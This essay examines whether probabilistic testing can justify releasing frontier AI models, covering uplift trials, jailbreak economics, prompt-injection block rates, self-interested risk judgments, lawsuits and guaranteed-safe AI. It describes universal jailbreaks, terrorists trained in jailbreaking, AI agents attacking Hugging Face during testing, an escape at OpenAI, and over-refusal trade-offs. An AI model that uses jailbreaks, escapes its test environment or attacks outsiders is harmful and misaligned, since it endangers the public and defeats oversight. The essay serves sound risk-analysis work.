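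Regulators approve medicines with even less certainty. If none of 3,000 trial patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, or 1,000 cases among a million users. Some dangers therefore emerge only after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

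However, these comparisons depend on a record of failures, and AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to Waymo's count of injury crashes. Four years without an AI-assisted catastrophe would rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only average rates above about three every four years. Most of those years would also have involved weaker models than today's.

People also rarely try to make cars or medicines fail, and one car crash doesn't make the next easier to cause, whereas someone who finds a jailbreak can reuse it and share it. Fields that do face deliberate attacks have stricter standards. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and its safeguards stopped 89 percent of prompt injection attacks in a test. Willison replied that "99% is a failing grade" in application security.

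The comparison with cars works better for failures that involve no attacker, such as an agent that cheats on a task or invents a fact. A developer could compare the model's error rate with that of the people who used to do the work, as Waymo does with human drivers. A cheating rate of 0.8 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often people cheat on similar tasks.

### How much a model adds

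A model that only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere adds little danger, even if its safeguards fail. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning but criticizes most evaluations for not systematically comparing models with existing alternatives. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), considering uplift, or what a model adds beyond those alternatives, helps keep restrictions in proportion to the risk.

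Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the argument to justify publishing the parameters of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI rated Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that Beam makes no material difference to these threats compared with similar open-weight models. Beam received this rating even though it scored 48.5 percent on one test of practical molecular biology, where 33 percent beats the median human expert. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 59.3 percent on the same test, and Beam came eighth out of 13 models.

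Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless.

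The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, although chance could explain the difference. Combining the results of all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

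This is reassuring, but the trial was too small to establish much. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The risk added by releasing a model depends heavily on the size of the uplift. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the model's help made a mass-casualty attack a hundred times as likely to succeed, which added about one successful attack every 40 years. If the help made success only 2.6 times as likely, it would add about one every 2,500 years. A trial of laboratory skills is some evidence against the most alarming guesses about mid-2025 models, although it can't measure how much they would raise an attack's chance of success.

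Those models are now more than a year old. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, one of its researchers notes in lessons published by METR (2026). In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) also found that bad advice had held participants back. They reexamined a step in which participants had to choose the right materials, a task that could be done entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) instead of 21 percent (12 of 56). Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

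AI may help most with work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their own result as a worst case, and that result would be a poor reason to release a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 without strong safeguards.

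Even a precise measure of uplift depends on what the developer compares the model with. Reflection AI can compare its model with Kimi K3, and the next developer can compare its own with both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify a release by how much risk it adds relative to competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) warns that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the comparison, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

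Small increases can also accumulate. If each release raises the risk by 10 percent over the previous level, no single increase looks serious, but after 20 releases the risk is nearly seven times as high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk can rise undetected when the baseline keeps shifting. Most mature safety-critical industries instead judge new systems against a stable baseline, using criteria set in advance. AI developers could do the same by comparing every new model with a fixed point, such as the tools available before language models.

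The developer of the most capable model cannot argue that rival models can already do as much. Anthropic argued instead that Fable 5's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That stops being true if somebody finds a reliable way around the safeguards.

### The cost of stricter safeguards

Katie Moussouris argued during the Fable 5 dispute that a model that refuses to repair security flaws mainly hurts defenders. Doctors and biologists have a similar complaint about biology filters. Judging a strict safeguard requires weighing the harm it prevents against the useful work it stops.

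Reflection AI's training of Beam shows how hard this trade-off can be to avoid. The company trained a separate version of the model for safety. One stage of that training increased refusals of harmful requests by 8.3 percent but reduced answers to harmless ones by 10.5 percent. The company later combined this version with a more capable one, which recovered most of the lost answers but gave up about half the gain in refusals. In the company's safety test, the finished model still answered about one in nine harmful requests and failed to answer nearly one in five harmless ones. These rates may not match those in ordinary use.

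The trade-off can change with model size, though. In an earlier experiment, Reflection AI enlarged the safety-trained version from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the training data. Mistaken refusals fell by nearly half, while performance on harmful requests got only about 3 percent worse.

A developer can also give professionals access while blocking the public, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5 and OpenAI with Astra's strongest hacking abilities. This answers much of the complaint, but not for people who can't easily prove who they are. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need the model as much as a large security firm does, but may find it much harder to get approval.

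Whether a stricter filter is worth the inconvenience depends on the harm it prevents. Suppose it blocks 10,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches, and each mistaken block wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time. The stricter filter is worthwhile only if each extra harmful request it catches would have done more than $10,000 of damage on average. A request for help with a scam email probably wouldn't do that much, but a request with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a $100 billion disaster has an expected damage of $100,000. In cybersecurity, a mistaken block can also cost far more than a dollar, for example if it keeps a hospital from getting help fixing its software.

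### Learning from release

Some failures appear only when people use a system for real work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of an older tool for predicting which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in actual use. Early release can also improve safeguards. METR's post argues that developers who deploy safeguards before they are urgently needed can use customer feedback to reduce false positives.

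A model that fails once in 100,000 requests will usually pass a test of 10,000, but a limited release that handles 50,000 requests a day will produce about seven failures in two weeks. If people notice every failure, the developer will almost certainly learn of the problem. If they notice only one in ten, there is about a 50 percent chance that no one will notice a failure in those two weeks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become better at withstanding the failures that nobody prevents. They call this resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central. Faster repair of software flaws and earlier detection of disease outbreaks would help, whichever company's model an attacker used. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly says that stronger defenses could help keep the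 added risk from new models low even as the models give people more uplift.

Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organizations can change. But institutions that adopt AI slowly may also be slow to build defenses against it, and attackers don't have to wait for them. Attackers also face practical obstacles, as the novices in the laboratory found, so the outcome depends on which side overcomes its obstacles sooner.

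Releasing a model is a good way to learn about its failures only if they are small enough to tolerate and easy to notice. A developer can tolerate seven rude answers but not seven sets of working instructions for a biological weapon, which it might not hear about until somebody used them months later. The sepsis tool's failures were also hard to notice, because patients develop sepsis whether or not the tool predicts it. A hospital had to compare the tool's alerts with its records to find out how many cases the tool had missed.

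The developer must also be able to undo the release. In its post, METR accepts a few months of higher risk while a trial is under way, but only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterward and the stakes are tolerable in the meantime. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within five hours of the government's letter. Reflection AI could not do the same with Beam because it is an open-weight model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes letting a company justify each open-weight release by comparison with its last one, because such releases cannot be undone.

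### Ordinary harms and catastrophes

All five arguments have some force for ordinary harms. Scams, bad advice and deleted files happen often enough for a developer to count them, and the developer can usually fix the cause before the total damage becomes enormous. It still has to count them and compare the result with how people managed before.

Zero failures is impossible, so perfection is a useless test for release, but this gives no reason to accept any particular level of catastrophic risk. The comparison with cars and medicines fails because there is no similar record from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Developers also can't rely on learning from failures after release, because the first visible failure could be the catastrophe. The loss to legitimate users whose work is blocked still matters, especially in cybersecurity, where that work might have prevented an attack.

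Only low uplift could justify releasing a model whose safeguards against catastrophic misuse might fail. The developer would have to measure uplift on the model it plans to release, with people at least as skilled as likely attackers, and against a baseline that doesn't rise with each new release. A model well behind the frontier might pass this test, but the most capable models probably would not, at least in the areas where they are furthest ahead, so their developers would have to show that the safeguards hold against attackers who adapt.

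## Arguments against relying on probabilistic safety

Developers often cite a low failure rate in tests as evidence that their safeguards will hold. Critics object that attackers' attempts don't resemble a random sample of tests, and that no test can measure probabilities as small as those that matter for a catastrophe. They also object that the companies that judge the risk profit from release, and that calling failures inevitable can excuse preventable ones. Some critics would replace testing with mathematical guarantees, or keep the most dangerous models off the market.

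### Attackers choose the worst input

An average failure rate predicts how often a system will fail when requests arrive more or less at random, but it misleads when someone wants the system to fail, as Anderson and Needham explain in *Programming Satan's Computer*. They compare designing against a hostile opponent to programming a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They studied cryptographic protocols, the exchanges of messages that computers use to identify one another. Such a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication.

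Suppose a model receives a billion requests a month, and 5,000 of them come from people who want to do serious harm. The safeguards miss 1 in 1,000 of those, so five get through. Then somebody posts a universal jailbreak that works 80 percent of the time, and every attacker adopts it. Now 4,000 get through, 800 times as many. But that is only 4 in every million requests overall, a failure rate that would still look excellent in a safety report.

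Attackers teach one another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help from AI models with weapons and planning attacks. They also mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks produced no universal jailbreak.

The best reply is to measure how much effort an attack takes instead of how often attacks succeed. This idea is older than language models. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) looked for measures of security like those engineers already had for reliability. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* discusses modeling break-ins by the attacker's effort, which would include education, skill and experience. FAR.AI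 now estimates effort in dollars, and AISI measures it in hours.

Random attacks can also indicate where skilled ones are likely to succeed. On the two models that Timm and colleagues broke, the success rates of random and expert-built attacks rose and fell together across models and kinds of harm, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert had mostly exploited the same weak points more efficiently. There is no such pattern for the two models that nobody broke in that study.

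However, a jailbreak that is expensive to find can cost little per user if many people use it. If an expert spends $50,000 finding a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $50 per person. If the developer catches it through monitoring after ten people have used it, the cost is $5,000 per person. Making jailbreaks expensive to find therefore protects the public only if the developer also notices and patches them quickly. Even then, it offers little protection against a harm that one person could cause with a single answer.

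### Probabilities too small to test

If a disaster would kill a million people, lowering its yearly probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million saves 99 lives a year on average. No practical test before release could show which of those two probabilities a developer had achieved.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far testing falls short for critical software. Their main example was the aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The standard needs to be this strict because fleets fly so many hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, logs about 100 million hours. If one critical system failed once per billion hours, the fleet would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure from that system, and each aircraft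 has many such systems.

Suppose a program fails at a constant but unknown rate λ and has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If an observer starts out treating every value of λ as equally plausible, the probability that the program survives another *t* hours is

∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) · *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The first factor is the chance of surviving *t* hours at a given failure rate, and the second is how plausible that rate remains after the clean test. When *t* equals *t*₀, the length of that test, the probability of survival is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure.

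The same formula works approximately for conversations. If a developer tests a model on 10 million conversations without a failure, the model has about a 1 percent chance of getting through the next billion similar ones without one. An observer who starts with more confidence in the model will calculate a higher chance, but mostly because of that initial confidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that 1,000 hours of testing could support an expected life of about a million hours only for someone who essentially believed that figure already.

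Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In test data from one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find frequent faults first and are left with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures to be confident in the repair. A developer that keeps retraining its classifiers may never get such a run on one version.

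Defenders of probabilistic safety reply that a safety case doesn't rest on testing alone. It can also cite the developer's methods, its record and the obstacles an attacker would face outside the model. Littlewood and Strigini considered this reply and found that such evidence helps, but only modestly. For example, if a company's method has worked on all *n* of its previous products, and an observer had no prior opinion of it, the expected chance that it works on the next one is

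(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After eight successes in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 90 percent chance that the next attempt will succeed. This estimate would be optimistic for AI, because each new frontier model differs from its predecessors in ways that could matter for safety.

A better reply is to design the whole system so that no single part has to be extraordinarily reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable architecture can make the combined risk easy to calculate. One such design pairs a complex protection system with a second one simple enough that it might have no faults. If the complex system fails on 1 in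 10,000 demands, and the simple one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most about 1 in 10 million.

Multiplying failure probabilities is safer when a complex system is paired with a simple one that probably has no faults than when several AI classifiers are combined, because classifiers tend to miss the same difficult cases and a faultless system would still handle them. For an AI agent, the simple system could be ordinary software that blocks outgoing email once the agent has read a stranger's message. A classifier that interprets language could not replace it, because nobody seriously expects one to be perfect. If an attacker can always beat the complex system, only the simple one still offers protection, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

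Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after about 20 years and still thought it was right. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that made doubts about the test equipment and whatever judges the results more important. The same applies to AI developers, who can run millions of automated attacks but depend on another model to grade the answers. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever setting a fixed limit on the reliability engineers could demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, so engineers could demonstrate much higher reliability for a simple permission check than for a chatbot.

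### Companies that judge their own risk

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning precautions that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them. They examined six red-teaming exercises on systems that included Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two early versions of Claude. All six revealed problematic behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three resulted in published examples of harmful behavior, and none came with a full account of its cost. They suggest that conflicting interests may keep a company's own team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team may recommend it but usually can't enforce it.

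These few publicly reported cases date from the early days of chatbots, when models were much less dangerous, so releasing the models may have been the right decision each time. The exercises also had practical value, since they found harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Tests can now stop a release too, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

The conflict of interest remains even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion but carry a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release would be a net loss for society. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. The release is profitable for the company because other people bear most of the risk.

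Insurers would normally reduce this problem by charging more for riskier products. However, Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites that warning against the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI testified in April for a bill limiting developers' liability for mass harm from frontier AI, then backed away from it after public criticism.

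Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They allege that the companies' business practices are unfair and create a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* quotes their objection that no industry has "the right to self-regulate" the development of such dangerous products.

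The plaintiffs allege that there is "no reliable method to control" these systems. The developers' own statements about jailbreaks largely support this claim if "reliable" means never failing, but outside testers' results count against it, at least for misuse, if the word means making harm much less likely. The complaint also relies heavily on executives' forecasts, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such a forecast is a serious admission, but it doesn't measure the risk from releasing any particular model.

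Some of the worst incidents happened before release. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. Withholding those models from release would not have prevented the attack, so a standard that covers only release is too narrow.

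Developers can reply that outsiders increasingly check their work. Embedded evaluators now have more access than earlier testers, though developers still control much of that access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, also grades AI companies' safety practices. But its summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

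Governments could set a standard that doesn't depend on companies' consent. The White House says it finalized a "voluntary" framework on August 1 for reviewing advanced models before release. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the group's lawsuit to obtain the framework's terms and the names of participating companies. The public can't tell how strict a secret review is, though it might still catch dangerous models. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, Hindustan Times reports.

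Relying on lawsuits instead of regulation may discourage developers from documenting their models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that developers who fear liability may avoid keeping records that could later help prove negligence. A law that requires developers to record and report failures would reduce that temptation.

### Inevitability as an excuse

Littlewood and Strigini showed that testing could not establish a failure rate of one failure per billion hours for aircraft software. In 2011 they complained that people were misusing such arguments to defend certifying the software without numerical evidence, on the grounds that the evidence was impossible to get. They had meant that engineers and regulators should take the missing evidence into account when deciding what to build.

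A developer can likewise misuse the claim that no model is perfectly robust. Like the impossibility theorems, it can't explain the wide gap in robustness between the models that FAR.AI attacked. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring a model's reasoning and internal signals, filtering its inputs and answers separately, and testing combinations of known attacks. Competitors already use many such defenses. If one of them would have stopped a jailbreak at a reasonable cost, the failure was preventable, even if perfect robustness is impossible.

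A developer with weaker safeguards might reply that it chose to block fewer harmless requests. That could be a good defense if the developer published how often its safeguards block harmless requests and how often they miss harmful ones, so that people could judge what they gained for the extra risk. The defense is harder to accept when a single tester can assemble hundreds of universal jailbreaks for weapons or cyberattacks.

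Defenders of probabilistic safety can fairly add that only measurement exposed the gap. The view does not excuse a failure that a developer could have prevented with little effort, and the best way to identify such failures is to compare failure rates and the effort attacks require. The objection therefore applies more to a common misuse of the view than to the view itself.

### Guaranteed safe AI

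Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of very dangerous systems to prove a quantitative limit on the risk. They compare current AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Their proposal has three components:

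- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or another guarantee that people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

One of their examples is an AI that translates software between programming languages, from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model covers the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. The AI can be an ordinary language model that nobody understands, because the verifier can check its translation.

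The guarantee in "guaranteed safe AI" may be a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider only levels 8 and above strong enough, which excludes automated red teaming, at level 4. At level 9, the verifier proves that the chance of failure is no higher than a stated number, which need not be zero.

Any such proof is also only as good as the world model. Suppose an AI acts over *n* steps, and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If somebody proves that the AI is perfectly safe according to the model, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least

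(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε, the chance of failure at each step, is 1 in 100,000, the chance of no failure is about 90 percent over 10,000 steps but only 37 percent over 100,000. A proof's main advantage over testing is that it can cover inputs nobody has tried, including the worst one an attacker could choose. A sound guarantee of this kind would answer the objections about attackers and tiny probabilities.

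The difficulty is defining harm. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether telling someone to stop taking a medicine is harmful depends on the person, the illness and what they do next, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. The rule could instead forbid advice that the AI believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden chemicals, may work until a capable system or a determined attacker finds a harm that isn't on the list.

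Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge these problems but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. This reply is only partly convincing, because refusal training can use examples and tolerate some vagueness, while a proof needs an exact statement. They also suggest using AI to propose specifications and find their flaws, or adopting cautious rules that forbid more than necessary. Such rules are easier to state, but they would block many harmless requests, as broad classifiers do.

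Their bolder reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model is that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity. But an AI could act effectively without containing a model that people could extract and check. A person misusing a chatbot may also need only one dangerous answer, which the AI could give without any elaborate plan.

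### What automated proof changes

In 2024, proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of specialist labor. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of it. By late 2026, AI systems were proving major mathematical theorems and writing proofs that computer programs could check. This has made the verifier, one of the three components, much more practical.

Skill at proving theorems hasn't solved the problem of defining safety. A proof needs an exact statement, and "this chatbot will never help anyone build a weapon" is not exact. For many current models, the statement would also be false under any sensible definition, because testers have found jailbreaks, so even a perfect verifier could only confirm that these models are unsafe.

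Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this difference in 1993. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs. The more fundamental problem, they thought, was that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real world. They thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems.

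Some useful problems in AI safety may be small enough to solve with proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could prevent harm even after a jailbreak worked, so the chatbot's safeguards would not have to be nearly perfect. "No data can leave this computer except through this channel" is also much easier to define than "no harm". Proving this might prevent an escape like the one at OpenAI in July.

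Even that proof would depend on the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behavior of their components. It also would not have prevented the incident at AISI, since the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. Automated proof therefore removes much of the labor of guaranteeing safety, but not the main obstacle for general-purpose chatbots and agents.

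### Withholding a model or an ability

A developer that can't show a model is safe enough can decide not to release it. The public then can't jailbreak it, but the developer's own staff may still use it, and the Hugging Face attack shows that internal testing can harm outsiders. Security teams also lose a tool that might have helped them, and a competitor or an open-weight developer may offer similar abilities within months. Withholding a model therefore mainly gains time, which is valuable if developers use it to improve safeguards or help others prepare.

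Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, make a different argument against keeping powerful AI in a few hands. They write that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", according to the Los Angeles Times, and compare AI to cars, which society made safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws instead of stopping people from driving. Their argument is a good reason to worry about permanent secrecy but a weaker objection to a delay, because seat belts took decades to become common and a pandemic would not allow that much time.

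The order the nonprofits want would also stop new development at the five companies. Unlike withholding release, that could prevent accidents during the testing of new models. The order would not bind developers elsewhere or remove models already in use, so its effect on total risk would depend on how far behind those developers are and whether they stopped too.

A developer can often withhold an ability instead of the whole model. This works well for abilities, such as sending email, that come from a separate tool or permission, but less well for hacking skill or dangerous knowledge that is closely tied to ordinary programming or biology.

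The case for withholding a model is strongest when a single successful attack could be catastrophic and no outside safeguard, such as a secure DNA synthesizer, would stop it. The acceptable probability of failure may then be far lower than a developer can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that software in this position can be left unused, used with limited confidence, or held to a less demanding requirement. They wanted anyone who lowered the requirement to present this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, without claiming more than the technical evidence could prove.
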